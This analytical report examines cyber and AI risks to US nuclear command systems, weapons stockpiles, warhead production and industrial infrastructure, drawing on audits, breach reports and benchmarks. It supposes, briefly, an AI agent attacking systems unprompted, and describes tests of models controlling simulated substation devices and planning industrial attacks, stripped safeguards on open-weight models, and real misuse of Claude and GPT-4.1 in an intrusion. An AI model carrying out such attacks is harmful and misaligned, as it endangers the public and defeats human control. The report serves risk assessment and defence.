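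Blair had learned this from interviews with military officials, and he did not report that anyone had used the flaw. An intruder who controlled a transmitter could send a message, but the crew would still compare it with their sealed codes. An AI system that controlled a transmitter could not work out those codes from data about it, so it would have to steal them or get help from people who had them. But the Navy's reaction suggests that it wasn't willing to rely on the codes alone.

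Hackers have also entered networks of the agency that builds US warheads, but those networks do not send launch orders. Public sources contain no example of an outsider gaining the ability to launch an American nuclear weapon. However, they describe enough overlooked connections that it would be unwise to assume every nuclear system is as isolated as its owners believe.

### What official reviewers found

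The Defense Science Board's 2013 study is the most worrying public official assessment. Its task force worked for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings. In military exercises, small teams playing the attackers had used hacking tools from the internet to disrupt the other side, often so badly that the organizers had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack. These exercises tested military networks in general, and the board did not report that any team had broken into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

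The board found that the military regularly evaluated the reliability of its nuclear forces but had not assessed most of the systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. It was referring to the few states that can spend years and billions of dollars creating weaknesses in well-protected equipment, including through suppliers and insiders. A 2007 Air Force study had examined part of this problem, but only for land-based missiles.

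The finding was about missing tests, so it doesn't show whether the systems would have passed. A senior defense official responded that the Pentagon had "great confidence" in the security of nuclear command, Paganini reported in *US nation’s military considered unprepared for a cyber-conflict*. Without the tests, it is hard to know what that confidence was based on.

The board still expected nuclear deterrence to work, but only because the few states capable of such attacks had a great deal to lose and the United States could probably identify who was behind a very large one. AI could weaken both parts of this argument. It may let smaller groups do some of the software work that used to require a state, and an AI agent acting unprompted would have no cities or armed forces to threaten in return. But attackers in the board's top category also need money and people to plant altered parts in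 a supply chain or recruit an insider, so their number may grow more slowly than the number of good hackers.

The board later recommended that new nuclear weapon systems not be "networked by default," Federal News Network reported. In another study, the board expressed "deep concerns" about cyber and electronic attacks on the systems that national leaders use to command in a crisis, according to Inside Defense.

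Congress now requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 could withstand a cyberattack. It also ordered an independent review of risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The gap the board identified may therefore be much smaller today, but the public has no good way to check because the Pentagon has released very little from these assessments.

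GAO's public reports on NC3 deal mainly with management, cost and schedules. In 2025 it reported possible delays and cost increases in some of the new systems. Its strongest warning about hacking came from a 2018 review of weapons under development, which found that testers had discovered serious weaknesses in nearly every system they examined. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. GAO did not identify the systems, so the result can't be applied directly to NC3, but it does show that new military equipment isn't necessarily more secure than what it replaces.

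### New networks and shared satellites

The Pentagon is replacing much of NC3, including its warning satellites, communications satellites and command aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that running and modernizing the system will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

The new equipment relies more on digital technology. Cortino and Murphy write that communications are moving to "internet-like networks" that may not be proven under the conditions of a nuclear war. VICE News reported that some experts questioned spending billions to replace a relatively safe system with one that might be more vulnerable. Hays considers the connections between old and new equipment a particular weak point because they can expose older machines whose designers never had to consider hacking.

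Keeping the old equipment has risks too. The type of part that apparently failed in Wyoming had caused trouble for more than a decade, and machines from the 1970s become harder to repair each year. Modern equipment can encrypt its traffic and detect some intrusions. Whether it makes NC3 safer depends largely on how many outside connections it adds.

Satellites involve a similar trade-off. The United States has relied on a few large, expensive ones, which General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets." The Pentagon now wants many more satellites in different orbits and is considering commercial systems. An enemy would find it harder to disable them all, but there would be more suppliers, ground stations and software updates to protect.

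Existing satellites for nuclear command and control go through a strict certification process meant to show that they will work as intended even under attack. Hays warns that the Pentagon is deploying new networks faster than it can decide how to certify them. He asks how much weight officers should give to a warning from satellites that have never met the nuclear standard. Officers who ignore the warning may lose valuable minutes, but trusting it could pass a commercial supplier's mistake on to the president.

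Using the same satellites for nuclear and conventional communications also makes attacks easier to misread. The main satellites for nuclear orders mostly carry ordinary military communications. An enemy might attack them to disrupt American operations in a conventional war, and American leaders might mistake this for the start of a nuclear one. Cortino and Murphy worry that AI-enabled cyberattacks could have the same effect and perhaps make the wrong country appear responsible. An intruder could cause this confusion without reaching a weapon or even intending to interfere with nuclear forces.

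### What AI changes

Missile warning has used automation for as long as it has used radar. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that early-warning systems use fixed rules to recognize a missile launch, then pass the information to people, who check it. NORAD more recently adopted Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Most of the AI in NC3 so far has been similarly narrow, built for one task.

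The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly, but by 2025 Strategic Command was telling Congress that it planned to use AI while keeping a human in the loop.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the military's Joint Staff, makes the case for AI in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He argues that AI could assess a possible attack faster by comparing sensor readings with past missile launches and intelligence about an enemy's forces. AI might cause a false alarm, but he thinks the added risk is modest because the present system is partly automated and can also make mistakes.

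Hays adds that clearer warning data could give leaders more time to talk. He also says AI could reroute messages when an attack has damaged the network, which would make an order harder to block. Long considers maintenance and logistics even safer uses for AI, because a wrong prediction about a spare part is unlikely to start a war.

Long is right to compare AI with the existing system instead of a perfect one. But nobody has published error rates for either, so his estimate of the added risk is a judgment. The past launches he would use as data are mostly tests and space launches. No country has fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at another, so an AI would have to learn to recognize such an attack from simulations and much smaller events.

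Where an AI sits in the system matters as much as its accuracy. An AI that gives officers a separate opinion could catch errors they miss, but one that merges the satellite and radar data into a single answer could have the same weakness as the shared computer in the made-up example above, where one fault defeats both sensors. An attacker might also defeat both by corrupting the AI's training data. Officers could guard against this by still checking the original data, but that would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

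Some specialists think that saving time could be dangerous. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting in February 2026, one panelist argued that delay often helps calm a nuclear crisis because it gives diplomats and leaders a chance to communicate. Participants also described AI models as "spiky," meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, which makes them hard to certify.

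Hays illustrates the danger of rushed decisions with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The example only partly supports critics of automation, because the ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending. People can misread correct computer output as well as trust incorrect output, and both mistakes are more likely when they have less time.

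Keeping a human in the loop is therefore only a partial answer. Long describes how a president's printed handbook of nuclear options could become, in small steps, a tablet, then a tablet that suggests information, and finally a system that recommends a course of action. A person would still make the decision at every step, but by the last one might have five minutes to evaluate advice whose reasoning nobody in the room could check.

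Long considers another use of AI much riskier. If a missile failed during an attack the president had ordered, an AI could assign another missile to the failed missile's target and work out which targets that would leave uncovered. An AI allowed to redesign attacks in this way would come close to having authority to issue commands, even if a human had approved the overall attack. The United States has announced no plan to give AI that role.

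### Other nuclear states and official secrecy

The Soviet Union went further toward automatic launch than the United States is known to have done. Once leaders had activated its Perimetr system and certain conditions were met, the system would enable a nuclear launch without further action from them. Long attributes this to the Soviet leadership's lack of a clear line of succession and its distrust of its own military. He suggests that a ruler with similar worries today might be tempted to have an AI make the launch decision after the ruler's death.

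In a fully automated launch system, corrupted warning data might be enough to release the weapons, so an attacker could cause an unauthorized launch without controlling a weapon. In the United States, a president would have to believe the false warning and order the launch.

A Soviet false alarm also shows the value of a skeptical human. In September 1983, a new satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as false, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles.

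Most nuclear-armed states have policies that require human authorization, according to Mishra and Reiner. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no means of verification and leaves both countries free to use AI for warning and advice.

Differences in launch procedures can change what an attack would achieve. British prime ministers write letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if they lose all contact with the government. Cutting communications with a British submarine therefore might not prevent a launch. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry similar instructions. There is much less public information about the systems in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so the American evidence is a poor guide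 to their weaknesses.

Even in the United States, the rules for certifying nuclear systems are secret, as are the details of modern weapon locks. The Pentagon's current nuclear handbook contains less about how launch orders work than an older edition did. Some of this secrecy helps security, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has fixed the problems its advisers found.

The government is also deliberately vague about when it would respond to an attack. A president might launch as soon as the warning seemed certain, wait for the first nuclear explosion, or wait until the attack was over. A false warning would be far more dangerous under a policy of launching early, because a president who waited would eventually realize it was false when no explosions came.

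## Weapons stockpiles and military access control: what audits and breaches show

The US government publishes much more about how it stores weapons than about how it would launch them. Auditors regularly check whether the armed forces can account for their missiles and ammunition, and have found many errors. Most are in records, and these matter less than they might seem to because an incorrect record doesn't move the weapon itself.

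### Why editing a record does not move a missile

Suppose a depot holds 40 missiles and a hacker changes the inventory database to show 38. All 40 are still behind the same guards and locks, and numbered seals would show whether anyone had opened a crate. At the next count, staff would find two more missiles than the database listed and would have to investigate.

However, people do move weapons based on records and labels. In 2006 the US military sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The assemblies contained no nuclear material, but the Pentagon did not realize what it had shipped until March 2008, despite rules requiring regular inventories.

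In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realizing that they carried nuclear warheads. The plane flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Several people had skipped checks that would have caught the error.

Neither case involved a hacker, but both are good evidence that a false record could misdirect a real weapon if the people handling it don't check. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could get the weapon, because the missiles went to another guarded American base and the nose cones to a friendly government. A thief would also have needed someone waiting where they arrived.

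People have stolen military weapons without hacking. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that the US military had lost at least 1,900 firearms during the 2010s, some of them to theft. The causes included unlocked doors and sleeping troops.

### False records and poor records

A false record could be more useful to an employee than to a distant hacker. If the employee steals two of the 40 missiles and changes the database to 38, the next count will match. The theft might still be discovered, because shipping receipts and the sending unit's records would show that 40 had arrived. The employee would have to alter those too, or work somewhere that nobody checks them against the database.

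GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025) examined Army ammunition that contractors were repairing at their own sites, including Stinger and Javelin missiles. Auditors took a random sample of 94 records from the Army's inventory system and found that the Army had not properly recorded 89 of them. The Army had no adequate procedure for comparing its records with the contractors'. It also could not identify the right sites at first, telling the auditors that five held ammunition and later that only two did.

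This doesn't mean that 95 percent of the ammunition was missing, and the sites held less than $1 billion of the Army's $41 billion in ammunition. But staff who are used to finding errors may mistake a deliberate change for another error. Poor records would also hinder an attacker who stole them, since even a very capable AI would have trouble using them to work out what was stored where.

The Pentagon's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, has found similar problems elsewhere. Its *Summary Report* (2025) draws lessons from 19 audits and evaluations of munitions over five years. It recommends that officials keep accurate inventories, review their physical security plans and check that storage buildings do not hold more explosives than is safe. The office withheld three of the 19 reports because they contained classified information. The 16 public reports contained 93 recommendations.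 The Pentagon had carried out 57 of them and agreed to the other 36 but not finished them.

The audits are good evidence that inventory records are often wrong. None of the 19 titles is about hackers getting into an inventory system, so the audits are weak evidence about how easily an outsider could change those records.

Audits also depend on access to the weapons, which war can restrict just when commanders most need an accurate count. In August 2025 the Defense Department's Inspector General published *Audit of the DoD’s Accountability Controls over War Reserve Stock for Allies-Israel* (2025), which covered American missiles and bombs stored in Israel. The auditors did not travel there because of the security situation, and the Inspector General acknowledged that this limited their ability to verify the inventory. That December, Defense News (2025) reported on another audit, in which investigators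 warned that enemies could acquire sensitive American weapons in Israel because of gaps in tracking them. The investigators blamed a lack of staff and changed conditions in Israel.

Hackers could disrupt deployments without stealing anything. If they changed a few inventory records and announced it, commanders might not trust any of the records until staff had recounted the weapons. In a crisis, the recount could delay deployments more than the false entries would.

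### Stolen shipping information

A spy may only need to steal the records. An enemy could use a list of missiles by location to choose which bases to attack and see where supplies were running low. Each shipping document might reveal little, but AI could compare thousands of them to estimate how many missiles a country had left. These records are an exception to the general rule that data alone does little harm, because an enemy with its own bombs could attack a depot without controlling it.

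Hackers already look for such information. In May 2025, American and allied agencies reported that Russia's military intelligence service had broken into companies delivering aid to Ukraine. The hackers obtained cargo details, routes, and train and container numbers. They also tried to get into cameras near border crossings and rail stations. The agencies did not report that Russia had used any of this to attack a particular shipment.

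The US military's Transportation Command relies on commercial airlines and shipping lines to move troops and equipment in a crisis. In 2014 a yearlong inquiry by the Senate Armed Services Committee found that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of the command's contractors at least 20 times in 12 months (*SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*). The committee learned of 11 of these intrusions by surveying a small group of contractors. The FBI or the Pentagon already knew of the other nine, but Transportation Command knew of only two of the 20.

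In cases dating back to 2008, the intruders took emails, flight details, passwords and computer code, and got into several systems aboard a commercial ship. The committee described no shipment that the intruders had delayed or redirected. It was still right to worry about disruption, because many contractors had to report an intrusion only if it affected military data, and some airlines hold almost no such data until a crisis begins. Congress has since required companies that are critical to military operations to report successful intrusions.

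In 2017, Sandworm, the Russian group behind the first Ukrainian blackouts, released malware called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread to the shipping company Maersk, which also carries American military cargo, and erased computers around the world. Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network. The malware delayed a great deal of cargo without falsifying any records. Maersk's ships could still sail, but staff at some ports could not tell which containers were on them, and trucks queued outside terminals whose gates depended on the lost software.

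### Weapons with computers in them

Modern weapons contain computers, and an intruder who took control of a weapon through them would not need to break into a weapons store. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that testers found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon they examined. GAO read reports of security tests that the military had carried out between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials, including some from nine weapons programs.

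Weapon operators often failed to notice an attack. One test team worked for weeks without being caught. Another rebooted a system, but its operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. In a third case, the system detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. In one program, engineers had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

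The tests may have understated the danger. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had just 41 hours, while a hostile government could spend years. Testers generally did not test industrial control systems. But the weapons were still in development, so engineers could fix some of the flaws before anyone used them. Program officials dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

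Guards and locks also matter for software security. GAO described one weapon that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or unauthorized people who could physically reach it, such as a visitor touring a ship.

The findings apply mainly to weapons in use, such as ships and aircraft with their computers and radios switched on. A missile in a sealed crate usually has no power or network connection, so hackers have little to connect to until someone takes it out for maintenance or loads it onto a launcher.

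More recent tests suggest some improvement. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) judges whether weapons could keep working under attack. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of 12 weapons and other systems as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyberattack. In the previous nine years, DOT&E had rated only 30 percent of 132 systems as survivable. The 2025 sample is small, though, and the ratings also cover other threats, such as missiles and jamming.

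The office also ran more than 70 assessments of how well military units could withstand cyberattacks. Its red teams, which act as enemy hackers, were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Better defenses probably explain part of this, but DOT&E also said the red teams needed more resources. In an earlier report, it had warned that staff shortages limited their ability to imitate the best foreign hackers. Networks that kept these teams out may therefore still be vulnerable to a well-staffed intelligence service.

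This kind of evidence may become scarcer. The secretary of defense ordered cuts at the testing office in May 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had too much work and were overseeing some weapons they knew little about. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had 173 weapons on its oversight list that May and then removed 90, some because the programs had ended or merged and others because officials decided oversight was no longer necessary. But the testing office's own report puts the number at 173 at the end of September, so it isn't clear how many weapons the office still oversees.

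### The agency that makes the warheads

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs, produces and dismantles American nuclear warheads. Contractors run its laboratories and factories. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) compared the agency's documents and practices with six basic steps that federal rules recommend for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibilities and monitoring networks continuously.

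| Computers | What they do | What GAO found in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office and design computers | Business work and warhead design | The NNSA had fully taken four of the six steps |
| Operational technology | Run factory machines and building controls | It had fully taken none |
| Computers in or in contact with weapons | Support the weapon itself | It had taken most, but had no strategy for the particular risks |

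Three of the seven contractors did not think it was their job to check their subcontractors' security. The NNSA agreed to all nine of GAO's recommendations and had completed three by mid-2024. It wrote the missing strategy for weapons in 2023 and worked out in 2024 what it would need to protect its operational technology. GAO's review covered management, so it provides no direct evidence of whether a hacker could have reached a factory machine.

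Hackers have reached the agency's office networks at least twice. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software that thousands of organizations installed. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. *Politico* reported that officials had found suspicious activity on networks at two nuclear weapons laboratories and at the NNSA office that transports nuclear weapons and materials. The Department of Energy said the malware had reached only business networks and had not affected its essential national security work.

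The second breach began on July 18, 2025, when attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Cyber Daily quoted a department spokesman as saying the department was "minimally impacted" because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service. He said the attack had affected a small number of systems, which staff were restoring.

Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. The claim is plausible because the government keeps classified networks separate, but five days into an investigation it was too early to rule out a theft.

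Microsoft linked the wider SharePoint attacks, which hit hundreds of organizations, to three Chinese groups (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). The company was still investigating whether others had used the same flaw. In October the trade publication *CSO* reported that foreign hackers had also used SharePoint flaws to enter the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. It was unclear whether the hackers were Chinese or Russian, and there was no public evidence that they had reached the production equipment.

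Neither breach gave anyone a way to take or set off a warhead. The NNSA's networks don't control the finished weapons, most of which are in military custody. An intruder who stayed for years might do more harm by altering design calculations or machine settings so that a part failed. The makers of fast16 apparently intended this kind of sabotage elsewhere. The faulty parts would still have to get past the engineers who inspect and test them.

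### Badges, gates and base power

A guard at the main gate of an American base typically scans each visitor's identity card, and the scanner checks a database to see whether the card is valid and the person is barred. Deeper inside, badge readers unlock doors for people on an approved list. The most obvious failures of these systems are not necessarily the most dangerous.

If the network goes down, many door controllers keep working from a stored copy of the approved list, but that copy won't show permissions revoked after it was last updated. Guards at the gate can check cards by eye, but this is slower and may let in someone whose card looks fine but is no longer valid. If the power fails, batteries and generators take over for a while. Once they run out, some electric locks open and others stay shut, depending on their design, though people inside generally must be able to get out. The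 padlocks and mechanical locks on arms stores don't need electricity.

False data in a working system would be harder to notice, because a guard might have no reason to question a stranger whom an intruder had added to the approved list. The stranger would still have to come in person and get past the same padlocks.

The public record on these systems is thin and fairly old. GAO found in 2019 that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps were not monitoring whether their bases used the electronic gate systems they had been given. In 2015 it reported that none of the armed services had a complete list of the industrial control systems that run services such as heating, water and power on its bases. Both findings show that headquarters lacked information, but neither shows that hackers had opened a gate.

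In the 2025 fiscal year, teams from the testing office, DOT&E, made nine attempts to get physical access to secure military facilities. At several, they found weaknesses that would let an intruder go on to attack the computer networks inside, and DOT&E then worked with the owners on fixes. It did not name the sites, so it is unknown whether any of them stored weapons. Such an attack would begin with physical entry, the reverse of what people usually fear from hackers, so an AI system would need a human accomplice or a robot to carry it out.

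Most bases buy their electricity from the local grid, so an attack on the grid could affect military security too. In April 2019 the Army cut power to Fort Bragg, one of its largest bases, for about 12 hours without warning to see how the base would cope with a cyberattack. A long outage would test the generators and make guards' work harder. It could also distract people from a theft, but it would not by itself let anybody into an arms store.

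### AI on military networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to about three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. The site started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later announced that it would add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Pentagon approved the site for unclassified work, including work with "controlled unclassified information", which the government does not release to the public.

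That category can include facts about weapons stores. When DoD OIG summarized its munitions audits, it left out the lessons from its work in Guam, Alaska, Hawaii and Japan because the findings were classified or controlled unclassified information. An employee could therefore have a legitimate reason to give a chatbot nonpublic details of munitions storage. What the chatbot can read depends on what users upload and which databases the Pentagon connects to it.

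Some AI handles much more sensitive data. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, runs on classified networks and combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find targets. More than 20,000 people were using it by 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that leading commercial models would soon be on all the department's classified and unclassified networks.

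Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone, because the Pentagon is exempt from the requirement that most federal agencies publish a list of their uses of AI. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still working with the armed services and universities to develop ways to assess the security of AI. Its report lists 72 cyber assessments in the 2025 fiscal year, only one of which was specifically about AI. The same report warns that shared cloud computing has concentrated risks from several missions. Risks could become concentrated in the same way if many units come to depend on the same few AI models.

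The risk to a weapons store, as to a substation, depends largely on whether an AI can do more than read data. An assistant that summarizes inventory reports could leak them or get them wrong. One that can submit shipping requests could set a movement of weapons in motion, although custodians would still have to approve it and check the load. If the same assistant also filled in the checklist the custodians rely on, a single error or intruder could corrupt both the request and the check, and the only remaining safeguard would be someone opening the crate and reading the serial number.

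## Tests of what AI can do with infrastructure data

Utilities and armed forces are giving AI models more and more documents, and spies steal similar ones. Two tests published in 2026 measured what models can do with such material. Models had to interpret files and network recordings from electrical substations in one test, and plan attacks on industrial systems such as water treatment plants in the other. Neither test covered nuclear command or weapons stockpiles.

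### Reading a substation's files

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five AI models on 81 tasks about digital substations, where relays and other devices exchange messages over a network instead of through separate wires.

Thirty tasks used configuration files, which list a substation's equipment, voltage levels and network connections. A model might have to count the functions that protect against excessive current, or compare two versions of a file to find equipment that someone had added without documenting it. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic. Some were harder because the model had to work out that messages in two recordings came from the same device. In the other 21 tasks, an agent connected to a live simulated device had to gather information or change something, for example by opening a breaker.

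The researchers ran the tests with and without specialized tools, which were ready-made functions for communicating in the protocols that substations use. Without these tools, an agent had to do nearly everything with general-purpose computer commands. The table gives each model's score without the tools, then with them.

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live simulated devices |
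| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 96%, then 95% | 85%, then 93% | 60%, then 98% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | 81%, then 97% | 90%, then 87% | 26%, then 82% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 86%, then 97% | 75%, then 87% | 31%, then 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78%, then 96% | 77%, then 83% | 48%, then 77% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47%, then 79% | 23%, then 33% | 40%, then 57% |

Without the tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was nearly perfect at reading configuration files but scored only 60 percent on live devices. It could identify what the equipment was for but had trouble composing messages that a device would accept. When the tools composed the messages, its score rose to 98 percent.

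The two open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, improved even more. With the tools, both did much better on live devices than GPT-5.1 did without them. One small team built these tools, and all five models got better at controlling the devices. This supports Langner's warning that specialists can package their knowledge so that other attackers need far less skill.

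The models still often failed at the hardest live tasks, such as falsifying a measurement or changing a protective relay's settings. They could find the values stored on a device but couldn't reliably tell which ones they could change, so they tried to overwrite read-only status values. They also lost their place in a protocol that requires questions and replies in a strict order, or misread its numeric codes. Some kept repeating themselves when a device didn't respond. Keppler and colleagues describe these failures for all five models together, but most must have come from the weaker models or from runs without the tools, because GPT-5.1 with the tools got almost everything right.

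Newer models have since replaced all five, so the low scores on live devices are probably out of date. The best scores on configuration files were already close to the maximum.

Even a perfect score on the live tasks would not show that an AI could black out a town. The devices were simulated in software, so an agent that "opened a breaker" had only changed a value in a program. The tests included no electricity, no manufacturer's software and no operator who might close the breaker again. The agents also started with a connection to the device, which an outsider would have to obtain. The recorded traffic has a similar limitation, because someone needed access to a substation's network to record it. Only the 30 tasks with configuration files come close to testing what an outsider could do with stolen documents.

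### Planning an attack

An attacker who understands a substation's files still has to work out what to do next. In *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, Sabin (2026) described in October a study by the security company Frenos that tested whether AI can do this. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. It gave the models an objective and information about possible targets, and the models had to put together the steps.

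Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their attempts, and the others did far worse. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded between 17.9 and 31.9 percent of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2 percent of the time and the best American one 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name any of the models.

Surprisingly, some frontier models did worse than one that anyone can download. They may have known less about industrial systems, or they may have refused to help. Many developers train their models to refuse requests to plan attacks, and Sabin does not say whether Frenos counted refusals as failures. If it did, the low scores may reflect the models' safeguards more than their abilities.

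The 36 percent score may matter as much as the 90 percent ones. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that once a developer has released an open-weight model, users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. They can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently has a 36 percent chance of success, three attempts will produce at least one successful plan about 74 percent of the time. But the attacker would still have to recognize a successful plan.

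The study is also hard to interpret because Sabin does not explain how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded. Engineers might have read the plans, or the researchers might have compared them with answers written in advance or used a simulation. Mitchell (2026), in *Frenos raises USD $1.52 million to boost OT security*, writes that the company's AI product works with digital twins, which are software copies of real systems. An engineer might approve a plan that only sounds right, while a simulation could catch steps that contradict the information about the target but not mistakes in that information.

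Nobody carried out the plans, so the 90 percent is the share that met Frenos's standard. The share that would have worked at a real plant could be much lower.

Frenos also sells security products to the companies such results would alarm. This doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the test without knowing which models it used. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Sabin that the harness was fairly simple and that a better one could have improved the scores. He is probably right, given how much the tools helped in CritBench.

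### The knowledge and time that AI can replace

Attackers can often send commands to an industrial controller easily, but they need to understand the machinery to know which commands will do damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) illustrates this with two attacks on Israeli targets. In one, an intruder changed valve settings in a food producer's refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The other involved ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants. Its makers had not finished the parts meant to control the equipment, and the malware deleted itself before doing anything.

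Help Net Security argues that knowledge of the machinery accounts for the whole difference. That goes a little too far, because an ordinary programming error made ZionSiphon delete itself. But AI could probably have helped its makers find the error and understand the equipment.

There is some evidence that AI can supply this kind of engineering knowledge. In *AttackLLM*, Ahmed (2025) used language models to generate attack patterns for an industrial control system from its data and design, and reported that they were better and more numerous than those from human experts. Ahmed wanted the patterns for testing software that detects attacks, since real examples are scarce and experts are expensive. A pattern can be useful for such tests even if it would do little damage in a real plant, so the result is weaker evidence about sabotage than it may seem.

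AI can also shorten the work of studying a target's network, which took intruders months in Ukraine. A model can read thousands of stolen files quickly, and if it runs on the attacker's own computer, it creates no traffic for the utility to notice.

Criminals have already used AI this way. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a January 2026 intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which Anthropic's Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. Someone also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze and summarize material from systems compromised in the same campaign, as OpenAI confirmed in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

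### What the data leaves out

Most infrastructure data gives an attacker no access unless it includes a working password or reveals an exposed connection.

The data also describes the past, so even an accurate diagram of Alder Road, the invented substation, would not show which breakers are open this evening or whether a maintenance crew is on site. A plan to cut power to the town might depend on a line that is already out of service.

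An attacker can sometimes get current readings from controllers that are connected to the internet. The security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated attempts to read values from industrial controllers between September and November 2025, according to Help Net Security. The attempts targeted 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. But a reading may be just a number, such as 412, with nothing to show whether it is a pressure, a temperature or a counter. The attacker needs the plant's own files to interpret it, and those files must still be correct.

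Suppose a plan for Alder Road depends on ten facts from the utility's documents, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of still being true. The chance that all ten are true is only about 35 percent. Even the network map that the attackers in Poland had made themselves only days earlier was probably incomplete.

AI can add mistakes of its own. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026) deals with AI-written programs for industrial controllers that use genuine software meant for a different manufacturer's equipment. Attackers who don't know the controller would depend most on AI, and such a program might look right to them.

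Stuxnet's makers apparently needed a test plant to be confident in their plan. AI could help an attacker build a much cheaper substitute, a simulation based on stolen files. But the simulation would reproduce any mistakes in those files, so a plan could pass every test and still fail at the real site.

An agent connected to the real system can notice when a step fails and try something else, so it depends less on a perfect plan. Researchers such as Zhou and colleagues have tested agents under those conditions. But a failed attempt may expose the attackers, as it did at the Saudi refinery.

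### Does obscurity still protect industrial systems?

For decades, owners of industrial systems could count on most hackers not understanding their equipment. Security specialists call this "security through obscurity", and several interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) said AI is weakening it. Thomas of Frenos said attackers can now learn from AI what they might once have needed from an engineer who knew the system.

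Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint said that there might be only 12 of a given system in the world. Hackers had little reason to study something so rare, because they could use what they learned only a few times. He argued that AI makes even a single target worthwhile, since the work may now take only "$3 and three minutes". He was speaking loosely, but AI is cheap for small jobs. In CritBench, a task typically cost about three cents and took about 25 seconds with GPT-5.1.

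Most of these specialists work for companies that sell protection against such attacks. Their argument is still convincing for equipment whose manuals are public. An analyst at the research firm Gartner similarly notes in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that AI can take in publicly available technical drawings and process manuals.

But a relay's manual is written for every relay of that model, so it doesn't include the settings an engineer chose for Alder Road or show which streets lose power when the relay trips. The utility keeps that information in its own files, and an outsider must steal it or get it from someone who has it. The tests do not show that AI can obtain this information, because Keppler and colleagues gave their models the substation files and Frenos supplied the information about its targets. Rare equipment may be harder still,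 since a model's training data will include little or nothing about it.

Hackers have stolen such files. Volt Typhoon took diagrams and documents from American utilities. Help Net Security reports that hackers who US agencies believe are affiliated with Iran have been copying project files from exposed controllers since at least March 2026. A project file contains the program an engineer wrote for a controller, often with labels explaining what each value means. AI makes these files more useful to a thief, who may no longer need a control engineer to interpret them.

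Companies may also reveal some of this knowledge themselves. According to Help Net Security, the security firm Kaspersky believes that industrial companies are asking public AI models to solve equipment problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from what the models learn. Attackers could benefit this way only if developers train their models on customers' conversations. Even then, general advice about repairing a pump could easily reach other users, but the exact settings of one plant are much less likely to.

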